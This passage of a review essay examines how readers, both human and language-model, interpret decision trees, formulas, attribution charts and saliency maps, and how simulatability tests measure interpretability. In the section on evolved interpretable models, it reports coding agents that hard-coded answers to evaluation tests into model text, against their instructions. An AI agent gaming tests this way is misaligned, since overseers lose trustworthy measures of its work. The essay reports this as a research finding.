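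Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, studied only trees, but in more detail. They wrote 98 questions about trees with 3 to 11 leaves that sort animals into classes such as mammals and birds. The 69 respondents included data-mining experts, other IT specialists and students. Of these, 52 answered everything and 17 did only the classification task.

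Respondents classified animals correctly 97.6% of the time and checked statements against a tree correctly 96.0% of the time. Their accuracy was lower, at 87.7%, when they had to work out which of an animal's features would need to change, or stay the same, for the tree to put it in a different class. A refused applicant wants to know something similar. Accuracy fell to 72.8% when respondents had to find an unusual property of a class, such as birds that don't fly.

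How far down the tree people had to read to answer a question affected them most. In the classification task, questions that required reading further down took significantly longer in 13 of 18 comparisons and seemed significantly harder in 16 of 18. The size of the tree mattered more when people judged it as a whole. Across 11 trees, the number of leaves correlated at 0.97 with average difficulty ratings. For the lender with 100 bands, this suggests that officers might cope with eight tests for one applicant and still find the 199-leaf tree very hard to understand, although no tree in the study was nearly that large.

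Piltaver and colleagues also showed respondents pairs of trees and asked which was more comprehensible, on a scale from −3 to 3. Several pairs showed the same tree displayed in two ways. Orange and Weka are data-mining programs that draw trees as diagrams.

| Preferred version | Alternative | Average preference |
|---|---|---|
| Orange diagram | Plain text | 2.31 |
| Tree with 4 leaves | Tree with 10 leaves | 1.92 |
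| Meaningful names for features and classes | Meaningless names | 1.54 |
| Orange diagram | Weka diagram | 1.1 |
| Shallow branches on the left, deep ones on the right | Random order | 0.56 |

Replacing plain text with a diagram made more difference than cutting the tree from ten leaves to four. An analyst who reports only the number of leaves therefore omits the tree's presentation, which matters at least as much to readers. The exact ranking is less certain, because each row comes from a single question. Respondents had also used Orange diagrams throughout the earlier part of the survey, which Piltaver and colleagues acknowledge may have biased them.

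People took longer when they had to read further, which fits the idea that officers would benefit from seeing sufficient reasons instead of full paths. But Piltaver and colleagues did not test this idea directly. They chose animals because everyone knows something about them, and they recommend repeating the work in fields such as bank loans.

Experts also did better than students. They were right 96% of the time about which features would have to change, compared with 83% for students, and 89% of the time about unusual properties, compared with 64%. Piltaver and colleagues warn that surveys of students alone could therefore be biased. This is a reason not to assume that experienced loan officers would do as well with tables as the business students did.

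## Whether interpretation depends on the reader's state of mind

In Piltaver and colleagues' survey, the data-mining experts and the students saw the same trees, but the experts answered more of the hard questions correctly. Results like this seem to support Ciatto and colleagues' claim that interpretation is subjective.

The view that interpretation depends on the reader's state of mind could mean three things: that readers differ in how easily they understand an object, that they take it to mean different things, or that no fact outside the reader makes one meaning right and another wrong. Evidence that some people find a decision tree harder to understand than others do doesn't show that every reading of it is equally good, since people can take different amounts of time to reach the same meaning. And when two people disagree about what a tree means, one of them may be mistaken.

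Suppose the analyst draws the lender's two-test tree with every "yes" branch on the left but forgets to label the branches. One trainee guesses the convention correctly. Another assumes that left means "no" and concludes that the network refuses people who have both high income and high savings. Both find the diagram easy, but the first trainee's reading matches 14 of the network's 16 decisions, and the second's matches only six. The second trainee is wrong about how the analyst drew the tree and about what the network does, and neither of these depends on what he thinks.

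The function I_A requires only the claim about ease. In their prose, Ciatto and colleagues go further and treat the meaning itself as subjective, though they never say that all meanings are equally right.

### Grasping an explanation

Philosophers of science have their own reasons for tying understanding to the person who understands. Erasmus and colleagues draw on three of these philosophers: Henk de Regt, Michael Strevens and Kareem Khalifa.

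De Regt holds that a theory is intelligible to a scientist who can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. The loan officer can do this with the plot of the network's decisions but not with the list of weights. A mathematician might see at once from the weights how the two neurons combine, so the list can be intelligible to the mathematician but not to the loan officer.

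On de Regt's account, understanding a phenomenon scientifically requires not only intelligibility but also an explanation that fits the evidence and is internally consistent. The trainee who reversed the branches finds his reading intelligible, since he can see its consequences without any calculation, but he doesn't understand the network, because the reading is wrong about ten of the 16 applicants.

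Strevens holds that understanding consists in grasping a correct scientific explanation, and he describes grasping as a psychological state. Khalifa says that a person understands a phenomenon to the extent that they grasp its "explanatory nexus". Both accounts require the person to be in a certain state of mind, but Strevens also requires the explanation to be correct, and Khalifa requires the grasp to resemble scientific knowledge.

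Erasmus and colleagues use these accounts to argue that an engineer may understand something that a radiologist doesn't, and the accounts support that conclusion well. They don't support the idea that each reader's meaning is right for that reader, which Strevens's requirement of correctness rules out.

A defender of the agent-based view could answer that these philosophers are discussing explanations of the world, whereas Ciatto and colleagues are discussing what the symbols in a diagram mean. Somebody has to choose what a symbol means, so its meaning might seem to depend only on that choice.

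### Interpretation in logic

Ciatto and colleagues say that logic inspired their definition of interpreting. Logicians do assign meanings to symbols, but logicians' definition of interpretation doesn't mention a reader. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Theory* gives the example "He is killing all of them". The sentence is neither true nor false until somebody adds that "he" is Alfonso Arblaster and "them" are the pigeons in his loft. Logicians call this added information an interpretation.

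The lender's tree can be treated in the same way. Its refusing leaf amounts to the statement "anyone whose x and y are both below 2 gets R". Three possible interpretations are:

| x | y | R | Is the statement true of the network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income band | Savings band | Refusal | Yes |
| Savings band | Income band | Refusal | Yes |
| Income band | Savings band | Approval | No |

Anyone can check the last column against the 16 decisions, and the result doesn't depend on how hard they find the task. The meaning of the symbols depends on the interpretation, which varies from row to row, and not on the person reading the table. Ciatto and colleagues borrow only loosely from logic. They keep the idea of assigning meanings, but they make the assignment subjective and ask how much effort it takes, whereas a logician would ask whether the statement is true.

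Two of the rows make the statement true, so a reader can't tell by logic alone which one the analyst intended and needs the analyst's legend. But once a sentence has a meaning, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts any other assignment as a misinterpretation, even if it makes the sentence true. People created the legend, as they create the "contracts" about symbols that Palacio and colleagues describe, but a later reader can still get it wrong.

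Logicians also use "interpretation" for building one structure out of another. For example, they can construct the integers from pairs of natural numbers by letting the pair (a, b) stand for a − b. Statements about the integers then translate into statements about natural numbers. This sense is closer to what Ciatto and colleagues call explaining, since it produces a new object from an old one.

The claim that no outside fact decides what something means is more plausible for what a decision means *to* someone. A refusal may mean to the applicant that he should save more and to the officer that she has a letter to write, and neither is misreading it. But whether the applicant is right still depends partly on the network. If his income and savings bands are both 1, moving up one savings band would get him approved, whatever he believes.

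### People who could see the formula

Experiments can test how much a reader's success depends on what they see and what they pay attention to. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four such experiments, with 3,800 participants in total and hypotheses published in advance. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear formula, which multiplies each feature by a fixed amount and adds up the results.

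The researchers varied only the presentation. They gave some people a formula with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others a formula with eight. Within each group, some could see the amounts in the formula and others saw only the price it predicted. The two formulas gave the same rounded prediction for all but one of the apartments.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments. Those who had a formula then guessed what it would predict for 12 more. Seeing the formula helped only when it was simple. People who could see the two-feature formula guessed best, and those who could see the eight-feature formula guessed worst, behind even those whose formula was hidden.

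Seeing the formula also made people worse at noticing a bad prediction. The researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it predicted a price that was far too high. Participants who could see the formula stayed closer to this prediction than those who couldn't. The result was the same when 750 other people did the task with prices a tenth as high.

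Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people who saw the formula were overloaded with information and so overlooked the unusual apartment. In a third experiment, participants estimated every price themselves before they heard about the formula. Those who then saw it corrected its mistakes better than people had in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants also read a note pointing out the unusual apartments, and for them the harm from seeing the formula essentially disappeared.

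This is fairly direct evidence that state of mind matters, because people used the same formula differently depending on what they had just done or noticed. The note is the better evidence, because the third experiment's improvement comes from a comparison with separate experiments. Still, the researchers could score the guesses only because the formula gave a definite price for each apartment. The results concern how well people understood the formula and are no evidence that its correct reading changed from one person to the next.

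### Data scientists who misread their tools

Being able to predict a model is different from knowing what a chart of it means. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied whether data scientists understood such charts, as they might be expected to. They gave each data scientist one of two popular tools, either the feature-scoring method SHAP or a tool for generalised additive models, whose output is a sum of separate curves, one for each feature.

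The researchers first watched 11 data scientists examine a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. They had planted six problems in the data. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which made the model's predictions jump at that age. Only four of the 11 noticed this problem. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six, yet rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One saw the jump at 38, said they didn't know why it was there, and decided that it "makes sense".

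Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience and asked them to describe the axes of the charts. One axis of each chart showed a score, and the researchers graded the descriptions of that axis.

| Chart | Accurate | Partly accurate | Only repeated the axis title | Did not understand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prediction | 5.6% | 16.4% | 23.4% | 54.6% |
| One feature | 1.9% | 7.5% | 43% | 47.6% |
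| The whole model | 1.9% | 1.9% | 48.2% | 48% |

People in the last column often thought that the scores were the model's predictions or the true labels in the data, so the same axis meant different things to different readers. But the tools define their scores, so the researchers could grade the answers, and reading a SHAP score as a prediction is a mistake. The survey is good evidence that meanings differ, but it also counts against the idea that every meaning is equally good.

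The exact percentages are less certain, because someone who only copied the axis title may have known more than they wrote. Kaur and colleagues also say they found it hard to separate a general understanding of the charts from a deeper one of the scores.

Participants also answered four multiple-choice questions about the charts. Their experience and familiarity with the material accounted for about 27% of the variation in their accuracy. Participants also read the charts of additive models more accurately than the SHAP charts.

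The researchers had also shown about half the participants charts with the feature names deliberately put in the wrong order, so that the least important features looked the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, but they were about as confident as the others that the explanations were reasonable. A reader's sense that an explanation is reasonable is therefore a poor test of whether it is true.

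A later experiment raises a problem for measuring interpretability by effort. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, asked 119 machine learning practitioners questions about a dataset and a model. Those with charts from interpretability tools spent about a fifth as long on the task as those without them, but their answers were 17% less accurate. Interactive versions of the tools didn't solve the problem. Kaur and colleagues propose that this happens because people stop looking once they have an answer that seems good enough.

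I_A depends only on effort, so a chart that leads people to stop early could get a high value, although time is only a rough sign of effort. A low-effort reading therefore needs a separate check that it is correct.

Readers' confidence can't serve as that check. In the 2020 survey, people who were more confident about their understanding read the charts more accurately, with a correlation of 0.49. But in the 2024 experiment, an exploratory analysis linked accurate answers about the data and model to lower confidence and more scepticism.

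### Predicting what an explanation will suggest to people

How a reader will interpret an explanation can sometimes be predicted, even if it depends on the reader's state of mind. In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) predicted fairly well how people interpret saliency maps of an image classifier's decisions. Their theory is that people start by assuming the AI will answer as they would, and that when they see a map, they compare it with the one they would have drawn to justify each possible answer.

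The theory uses Bayes' rule. For an image x, a map e and a possible answer c, the reader's belief that the classifier answered c is

P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) P(c | x) / Σ p(e | c′, x) P(c′ | x),

where the sum runs over the possible answers c′. P(c | x) is what the reader believes before seeing the map. The term p(e | c, x) is larger the more the map resembles the reader's own map for that answer. It is proportional to exp(−λ(1 − s)), where s is the similarity, from 0 to 1, and λ sets how quickly the term falls as the maps diverge.

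In one trial, participants first thought the classifier had answered "toaster", but the map led them to conclude, correctly, that it had answered "quill". Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader is at first 70% sure of "toaster" and 30% sure of "quill". The map has a similarity of 0.3 to the one she would draw for a toaster and 0.8 to the one she would draw for a quill, and λ is 5. The map then favours "quill" by a factor of exp(5 × 0.5), or about 12, and her belief in "quill" rises to 84%.

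Yang and colleagues tested the theory on 89 images, 30 of which the classifier had got right. One group of 41 people chose between two answers without a map, and another group of 46 chose with one. Other participants marked the regions they thought mattered for each answer, and the researchers averaged these marks into a human map to compare with the real one.

Without maps, people expected the classifier to be right in 73% of trials. The maps helped most on images that the classifier got wrong, where people's guesses matched its answers about 14 percentage points more often than without maps. On images it got right, their guesses matched slightly less often. The maps made guesses worse for 33 of the 89 images, and the theory also covered those cases. Its predictions of how often people would guess the classifier's answer correlated at 0.86 with how often they did.

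Under the theory, interpretation depends heavily on the reader, because people with different expectations will draw different conclusions from the same map. Yet the researchers predicted those conclusions without access to anyone's mind, using what other people had guessed and drawn. Interpretation can therefore depend on the reader and still be measured, at least for the average reader.

The evidence is weaker for individuals. The correlation compares averages across participants, so it doesn't test whether the theory can predict differences between individual readers. Yang and colleagues also excluded people whose drawings were too far from the group's average, on the grounds that attentive people tend to agree. This removed 95 of 160 people in one condition. Some were probably careless, but the rule would also remove attentive people who saw the images differently, and these readers matter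 most to the claim that meanings vary.

### What a prediction test can detect

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues call interpretability a latent property, meaning that researchers cannot observe it directly but can study how it affects what people do. So an analyst who cannot observe the officer's I_A can still count how many of the network's decisions the officer predicts from the tree.

*Explain to Decide* (Rogha, 2023) reports a distinction by Bibal and Frénay that explains why such tests need people. Researchers can compare models of the same type, such as two random forests, using measures based only on the models. To compare models of different types, such as a tree and a network, they have to ask users about the representations.

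Simulatability is how well someone can predict a model's outputs with the help of an explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two ways to test it. In forward simulation, the reader gets an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the reader sees an input with its output and explanation, then predicts the output for a changed input. For example, the lender could tell an applicant that the network refused him because both his bands were below 2, then ask him what it would decide if his savings band rose to 2.

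Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, used the counterfactual version with people. They took 50 yes-or-no questions that a language model had answered and altered each in seven ways, for example by changing "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" to ask about a sports car. Participants predicted the model's answer to the altered question, first without the model's explanation and then with it. They were told to predict what the model would say, not to give their own opinion.

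The explanations made people's predictions more accurate, but the size of the benefit depended strongly on how Hong and Roth altered the questions. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Limpijankit and colleagues in which explanations helped more with tasks that drew on skill than with tasks that drew on knowledge.

The lender would have the same difficulty choosing questions. An officer who remembers only "approve if income is at least 2" will do better on questions about income band 3 than on those about band 1. A simulatability score therefore depends on the questions asked, much as fidelity depends on the inputs used.

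Two readers can also get the same total score with different interpretations. Suppose one officer adopts the income rule and another adopts "approve if savings are at least 2". Each correctly predicts 12 of the 16 decisions, but they disagree about eight applicants. An analyst would see this difference by comparing their answers case by case.

Sometimes even the individual answers do not show how a person thinks the network works. Two officers might both predict all 16 decisions, although one believes the network adds the bands together and the other believes it looks up each combination in a stored table. No question about the existing applicants can distinguish these beliefs, but a question about a new income band 4 might. The first officer would expect an approval even with no savings, while the second would have no basis for an answer. The analyst could also ask the officers how they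 think the network works. Hong and Roth had participants write a short justification for each prediction, and Kaur and colleagues learned about the misread axes by asking for descriptions.

Readers, including software readers, can also score well without using the explanation. An experienced officer, for example, could guess many of the lender's decisions without looking at the tree. For this reason, Yang and colleagues needed a group that saw no maps, and Hong and Roth asked for predictions before showing the explanation.

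With those precautions, a prediction test gives observable evidence of a reader's state of mind. It works best when the analyst has some idea of how people might misread the display and chooses cases that would reveal those mistakes. One applicant with income 3 and savings 3 would be enough to catch the mistake of the trainee who read the branches the wrong way round, because he would predict a refusal and the network approves.

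## Language models as readers

Ciatto and colleagues allow the reader to be a program as well as a person, and since 2025 researchers have tested language models as readers on a large scale. *Self-CTRL* (2026), which describes a training method for language models, counts an explanation as useful if it helps an outside simulator, such as "a user or a piece of code", predict what a model will do on related inputs.

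A language model is easier to test as a reader than the loan officer because an analyst can save its exact version and instructions, ask it thousands of questions and repeat the test next year.

### Turning answers into a score

Suppose the lender's analyst gives a language model the two-test tree as text and asks it to predict the network's decision for each of the 16 applicants. The language model gets 14 right by following the tree. Without the tree, it might guess that the lender wants bands that add up to at least 4, and get 12 right. The tree would then raise the language model's accuracy from 0.75 to 0.875.

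Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide such a gain by the largest gain that was possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

For the lender's tree, this is 0.125/0.25, or 0.5. A value of 0 means the explanation didn't help, and a negative value means it misled the reader.

A reader that follows this tree exactly can score at most 0.5, because the tree is wrong about two applicants. A reader that follows the rule "approve if income plus savings is at least 3" could score 1. A mediocre score can therefore come from an inaccurate explanation or from a reader that cannot follow an accurate one.

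### Evolving models for a software reader

In *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) generate data from a known formula, fit a model to the data and print the fitted model as text. They give GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, only this text and a question about that model, so in principle no surrogate is involved. The fitted model's score is the share of 200 questions, which they call tests, that GPT-4o answers correctly within a numerical tolerance.

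| Group | Tests | Typical task for the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 32 | Name the feature with the largest effect |
| Point simulation | 43 | Predict the output for a given input |
| Sensitivity | 32 | Work out how the output changes when an input changes |
| Counterfactual reasoning | 28 | Find the input value that gives a stated output |
| Structure | 28 | Judge whether ten operations are enough to compute the output |
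| Complex functions | 37 | Predict outputs for data with curves, thresholds or interactions |

The tests vary greatly in difficulty. Across all the models, GPT-4o named the most important feature 97% of the time but solved the basic counterfactual problem only 25%. In one case it failed even though the text contained a short linear formula with everything it needed. A refused applicant who wants to know how much more he must save faces the same kind of problem. Participants in Piltaver and colleagues' survey also found such questions harder than plain classification.

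Singh and colleagues then used the score as a target. A coding agent (Claude Code or Codex) edits a single Python file that defines a type of model. It runs 43 of the tests, measures prediction error on 65 datasets and records both results, then repeats this with new ideas until someone stops it. The researchers held out the other 157 tests for a final check. Nine runs produced 467 models, which the researchers compared with 16 existing ones.

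| Model | Score on held-out tests | Prediction rank (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN, a pretrained network for tables | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Small tree variant with 8 leaves | 0.66 | between 0.60 and 0.82 |
| Ordinary linear regression | 0.69 | between 0.60 and 0.82 |
| HingeEBM (evolved) | 0.71 | 0.19 |
| TeacherStudentRuleSpline (evolved) | 0.80 | 0.36 |

The rank is a model's average position across the 65 datasets, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. HingeEBM predicts almost as well as TabPFN, and GPT-4o answers questions about HingeEBM slightly better than questions about linear regression.

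Some evolved models did well on the 43 tests but much worse on the held-out ones. When Singh and colleagues inspected these models, they often found answers to the 43 tests written into the printed text, which the instructions had forbidden. With these models excluded, scores on the two sets of tests had a correlation of 0.65.

The evolved models also helped agents with whole data analyses. Singh and colleagues gave four agents 13 datasets, each with a research question and a reference analysis by experts. GPT-4o graded the agents' work out of 10. Access to ten of the evolved models raised the average grade by 72.5% for the weakest agent (from 4.36 to 7.52) and by 7.9% for the strongest (from 8.09 to 8.73). The other two agents' grades rose by 47.0% and 32.3%. On a mortgage dataset, HingeEBM's printed coefficients helped agents notice a small effect of the applicant's gender.

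Recommending either of two established packages of interpretable models instead changed the average grades of the two weakest agents by at most 3.4%, so the advice to use a particular package explains little of their gains. The same recommendations raised the strongest agent's grade by up to 2.8%, about a third of its gain. A greater concern is that GPT-4o graded the analyses and had also been the reader for which the search optimised the models, so it may have given higher grades to the kind of output they encourage.

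### What the printed text leaves out

HingeEBM predicts in two stages. The first is a formula in which each feature's effect can change slope at certain points. The second is a separate model that corrects the formula's errors. The printed text omits the second stage, reduces each feature's effect to a single slope, and is labeled "Ridge Regression", the name of a different and simpler method.

In an example from Singh and colleagues, a feature has a slope of 1.5 above zero and 0.3 below it, but the printed formula has a slope of 1.54 everywhere. When that feature is −2 and the others are 0, the true formula gives −0.6, while the printed formula gives about −3.2. The hidden second stage is meant to capture this change in slope.

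So the text describes a surrogate, and a reader who simulates that surrogate perfectly will still be wrong wherever it differs from the full model. Some of these differences lower the test scores, because many answers are graded against the fitted model's predictions. But the tests use synthetic data, whereas the prediction rank comes from the 65 datasets. HingeEBM adds its second stage only if doing so explains more than a tenth of the remaining variation. Its text could therefore be nearly exact in the tests and much rougher on the datasets where HingeEBM predicts well. Measuring the text's fidelity on those datasets would show how often this happens.

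### Changing the reading model

To see how far the scores depended on GPT-4o, Singh and colleagues rescored 41 of the models with two other readers. GPT-4o's scores correlated at 0.83 with those from GPT-5.4 and at 0.85 with those from Claude Haiku 4.5, which was given slightly different instructions. The ranking stayed mostly the same, and the evolved models still offered the best combinations of score and predictive performance.

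Individual scores changed much more. Gradient-boosted trees, a standard model that adds up the predictions of many small trees, fell from 0.53 with GPT-4o to 0.15 with GPT-5.4, and TabPFN fell from 0.17 to about zero. Small decision trees scored higher with GPT-5.4. When the text lacked the necessary information, GPT-5.4 often declined to answer, whereas GPT-4o guessed and was sometimes right. Much of TabPFN's original score may therefore have been luck.

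The choice of reader also affected what the search produced. With GPT-5.4 as the reader throughout, the coding agent favoured linear models and compact trees over models like HingeEBM. The best of them scored between 0.71 and 0.73, only slightly above linear regression's 0.69.

For a named reader, this approach provides the meaningful differences that ε-clarity needs. An analyst could set ε at 0.3 and require the reader to answer 30 percentage points more of the questions correctly. Unlike a count of leaves or coefficients, the same scale applies to trees, formulas and networks. The scores are also repeatable, with a standard deviation below 0.03 over three runs for both GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. But if a contract required "a score of at least 0.5", the gradient-boosted trees would pass with one reader and fail with the other. The contract would have to specify the reader, its instructions and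 the questions.

### Right answers from prior knowledge

A language model might answer correctly without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché and colleagues tested this with programs that classify text, such as ones that sort film reviews into positive and negative. They built on *ConSim* (2025), a framework Poché had developed with other colleagues for using language models as readers.

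In the fullest version of the test, the reader sees 20 texts with the classifier's labels, along with explanations. It then predicts the classifier's labels for 20 more texts. The researchers choose the texts so that the classifier is wrong about half of them. A reader that ignores the classifier and always gives the true label should therefore score about 0.5.

A language model given only a task description and the class names scored above 0.7 on several datasets. To reach 0.7, it must match at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, even if it matches all of the classifier's correct answers. The language model had seen none of the classifier's behaviour, so presumably the same texts misled both models.

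On film reviews, the language models' prior knowledge made it harder for them to predict the classifier's output. Given only the class names, all four models identified the true sentiment more than 90% of the time. As a result, they matched the classifier on only about half of the reviews, and explanations barely changed this.

Explanations based on concepts, themes that a method finds in the classifier's internal activity, generally raised three of the readers' scores by one to three percentage points. The fourth reader, Llama-3.1-8B, scored lower with explanations than without them in all five comparisons. It may have been the weakest reader, since it also agreed less with the classifiers. Explicitly telling a reader to reproduce the classifier's answers, even when it disagreed with them, tended to lower its score.

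*ConSim* replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_0" to stop the reader from relying on prior knowledge. Poché and colleagues show that an explanation can then score well just by revealing the hidden name. They added a baseline that explains "Class_0" only by giving its name, such as "surgeon". This reveals nothing about how the classifier recognises surgeons, but it lets the reader classify the texts for itself. The baseline scored 0.022 higher than the best real explanation method and 0.138 higher than no explanation. When the class names were visible, its advantage over no explanation was only 0.002.

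Singh and colleagues' tests largely avoid the first problem because nobody has prior knowledge of invented features called x0 and x1. Some evolved models printed answers in their text, which is close to the second problem because those answers also raised the score without describing the model.

Poché and colleagues used readers with at most 15 billion parameters and no step-by-step reasoning, on mostly familiar tasks, so these results don't show that readers always ignore explanations. The explanations helped most when the classes were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance.

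Mayne and colleagues report more favourable results. They had 18 language models answer questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain their answers. Five other language models then predicted the first models' answers for similar cases that differed in at most two features. The explanations improved these predictions, with a normalised gain of between 11% and 36.5%.

They also replaced each explanation with one from a different language model that had given the same answer. These substitutes helped less, even when they came from a stronger model. If explanations only helped readers solve the task, their source should not have mattered in this way. Still, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five readers to the wrong prediction.

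*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* indicates how much of the benefit is general. Showing a reader one Llama model's step-by-step reasoning raised the reader's exact matches with that model's answers by 24.0 percentage points, and with other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. So about three quarters of the gain would have appeared even if the reasoning had come from a different model.

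An analyst can design questions to test whether a language model is reading a tree or relying on prior knowledge. For example, she could alter the lender's tree so that it refuses everyone in the top savings band, and ask about those applicants. A language model that relied on its general knowledge of lending would wrongly predict approvals.

### Training the reader

Researchers can also train a small language model on explanations instead of showing them to a finished one. The same paper, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, describes a test in which one "student" is trained to imitate a language model's answers and a second is trained on the answers and explanations together. Both then answer new questions without explanations, and the score is how much better the second student matches the original model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026)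 also trains a simulator and compares it with one trained without explanations.

This changes what the score measures, because a student has to learn something general from many explanations, while an ordinary reader can copy a useful fact from the one it is given. The two methods agreed fairly well about step-by-step reasoning, but their agreement was weak or even negative for sentences that listed the most important parts of the input. An explanation that helps one kind of software reader can therefore be of little use to another.

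A trained student also needs a baseline, because it may predict well from having learned the task. Only its advantage over the student without explanations is evidence that the explanations help.

### Software readers in place of people

Many researchers use language models as readers because studies with people are slow and expensive. They then use the scores to draw conclusions about people, but those conclusions require separate evidence.

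Hong and Roth asked people and language models the same kind of question. Explanations raised the accuracy of their 28 human participants only from 61.4% to 63.4%, although average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. In the wider experiment with language models, the average gain was about 15 percentage points for a stronger reader and 30 for a weaker one. On the questions that people also answered, the human and language-model predictions matched about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random yes-or-no answers.

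Some of the software readers' gain may come from answering more often. Before it saw explanations, the weaker reader was right on only 40.5% of one set of yes-or-no questions. Random guessing would get about 50%, which suggests that the reader often gave no answer.

Even if the scores differ, a language model might rank explanations in the same order as people do. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, work out when this is guaranteed. Let e₁ and e₂ be the amounts by which the language model's average scores for two explanations exceed the human averages h₁ and h₂. The order is the same whenever

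|e₁ − e₂| < |h₁ − h₂|.

In one of these human studies, people learned to predict blood alcohol levels. They scored 63.6% after counterfactual explanations and 61.4% after causal ones. A language model that scored 20 points higher than people in both conditions would preserve that order. If it scored 17 points higher after counterfactual explanations and 20 points higher after causal ones, the order would reverse, with 80.6% against 81.4%. Small differences between explanations are therefore the hardest to check with a language model.

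Kenny and colleagues tested 14 language models on adaptations of five human studies. In one study, healthcare professionals had used three dashboards of explanations to improve a model. For 12 of the 14 language models, the ranking of the dashboards correlated positively with the human ranking, but only five of the correlations were clearly above zero. With three dashboards, half of all possible rankings correlate positively, so about seven of the 14 would do so by chance. Kenny and colleagues recommend such tests to complement studies with people, not replace them. Singh and colleagues leave open whether the texts that suit GPT-4o would also suit a human reader.

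## Formal definitions that include the reader

Ciatto and colleagues represent the reader in their formulas as a number, I_A, but never say where the number comes from. Kevin Murphy, who wrote a 2023 textbook on machine learning, claims that interpretability has no universal, mathematical definition and never will. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) cite that claim in *Foundations of Interpretable Models* but offer a mathematical definition anyway. They define the reader, like the model, as a function that takes inputs and gives answers.

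### Two routes to one answer

They call their condition inference equivariance. It compares two routes from an applicant to a decision in the reader's own terms. On one route, the model processes the input and somebody translates its output for the reader. On the other, somebody translates the input and the reader works out the answer herself. The model is interpretable for her if both routes give the same answer for every input:

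h(τ(x)) = τ(m(x)) for every input x,

where m is the model, τ is the translation and h is the reader's own way of reaching an answer, or her mental model.

The lender's network receives two numbers and returns 1 or 0. The map τ turns the first number into an income band, the second into a savings band, an output of 1 into "approve" and an output of 0 into "refuse". In this example, the input is (1, 1), and a loan officer approves anyone whose bands add up to at least 3.

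1. **Model first.** The network returns 0, which translates to "refuse".
2. **Translation first.** The input becomes "income band 1, savings band 1". The officer adds the bands, gets 2 and answers "refuse".

The two routes also give the same result for the other 15 applicants. The network is therefore interpretable for this officer, even if she cannot understand its weights.

A second reader can only compare a single band with a threshold. Suppose he uses the one-test tree's rule, "approve if income is at least 2". For an applicant with income 0 and savings 3, the network's output translates to "approve", but he answers "refuse". No other income threshold would make the routes agree for every applicant. The network refuses an applicant with income 2 and savings 0 but approves one with income 2 and savings 1, and any rule based only on income gives both the same answer. The same argument with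 income and savings swapped rules out any rule based only on savings.

Barbiero and colleagues treat interpretability as a matter of degree, so they would call the network partially interpretable for him. It can also be fully interpretable in only one region, as it is in income band 1 if he uses the local savings rule.

The 2025 definition concerns the rule that a reader actually uses. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) requires only that a suitable rule exist among those the reader could use, the set Hm. Suppose an officer can add but wrongly believes that the lender wants a total of at least 4. She is wrong about the four applicants whose bands total 3, so she fails the 2025 test. The network still meets the 2026 condition for her, because she could have used the right cutoff. Prediction tests of people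 and language models measure something close to what the 2025 definition requires.

### Why a full check is out of reach

The 2026 paper argues that being able to predict a model's outputs is necessary for interpretability but not enough. It adds three conditions, each of which responds to a problem with requiring only prediction.

One problem is that a guarantee requires checking every possible combination of input values, and each added input multiplies the number of combinations. Two inputs with four bands each give 16 possible applicants, but 30 such inputs give 4³⁰, or more than a billion billion. A black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, about 10³⁰. Both papers wrongly say that this exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is usually estimated at around 10⁸⁰. Their conclusion still holds, because a computer making a billion checks a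 second would need about 40 trillion years to check every version.

An analyst who doesn't need a guarantee can use a sample. If an officer correctly predicts all 300 decisions in a random sample, the analyst can be 95% confident that the officer would be wrong about fewer than 1% of applicants drawn in the same way.

To make the full check smaller, Barbiero and colleagues require information invariance. The model's inputs X must pass through a more compact variable Z that keeps everything relevant to the output Y:

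I(Y; Z) = I(Y; X), with H(Z) much smaller than H(X).

H is entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify a variable, and I is mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. For the lender, Z could be the total of the two bands. If all 16 applicants are equally likely, the pair of bands has an entropy of 4 bits and the total has 2.66. Either one reveals all 0.95 bits of the decision. With the total, the officer's table needs only seven rows instead of 16.

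The 2025 paper proves that a shorter check is possible exactly when such a compact set of variables exists and the translation preserves meaning. The proof counts rows in a table, so it doesn't cover an analyst who knows something else about the functions. Suppose she knows that raising a band never turns an approval into a refusal in either the network or the officer's rule. She then needs to check only the four approved applicants with a total of 3 and the three refused applicants with a total of 2, because if the officer's rule is right about those seven, it is right about everyone.

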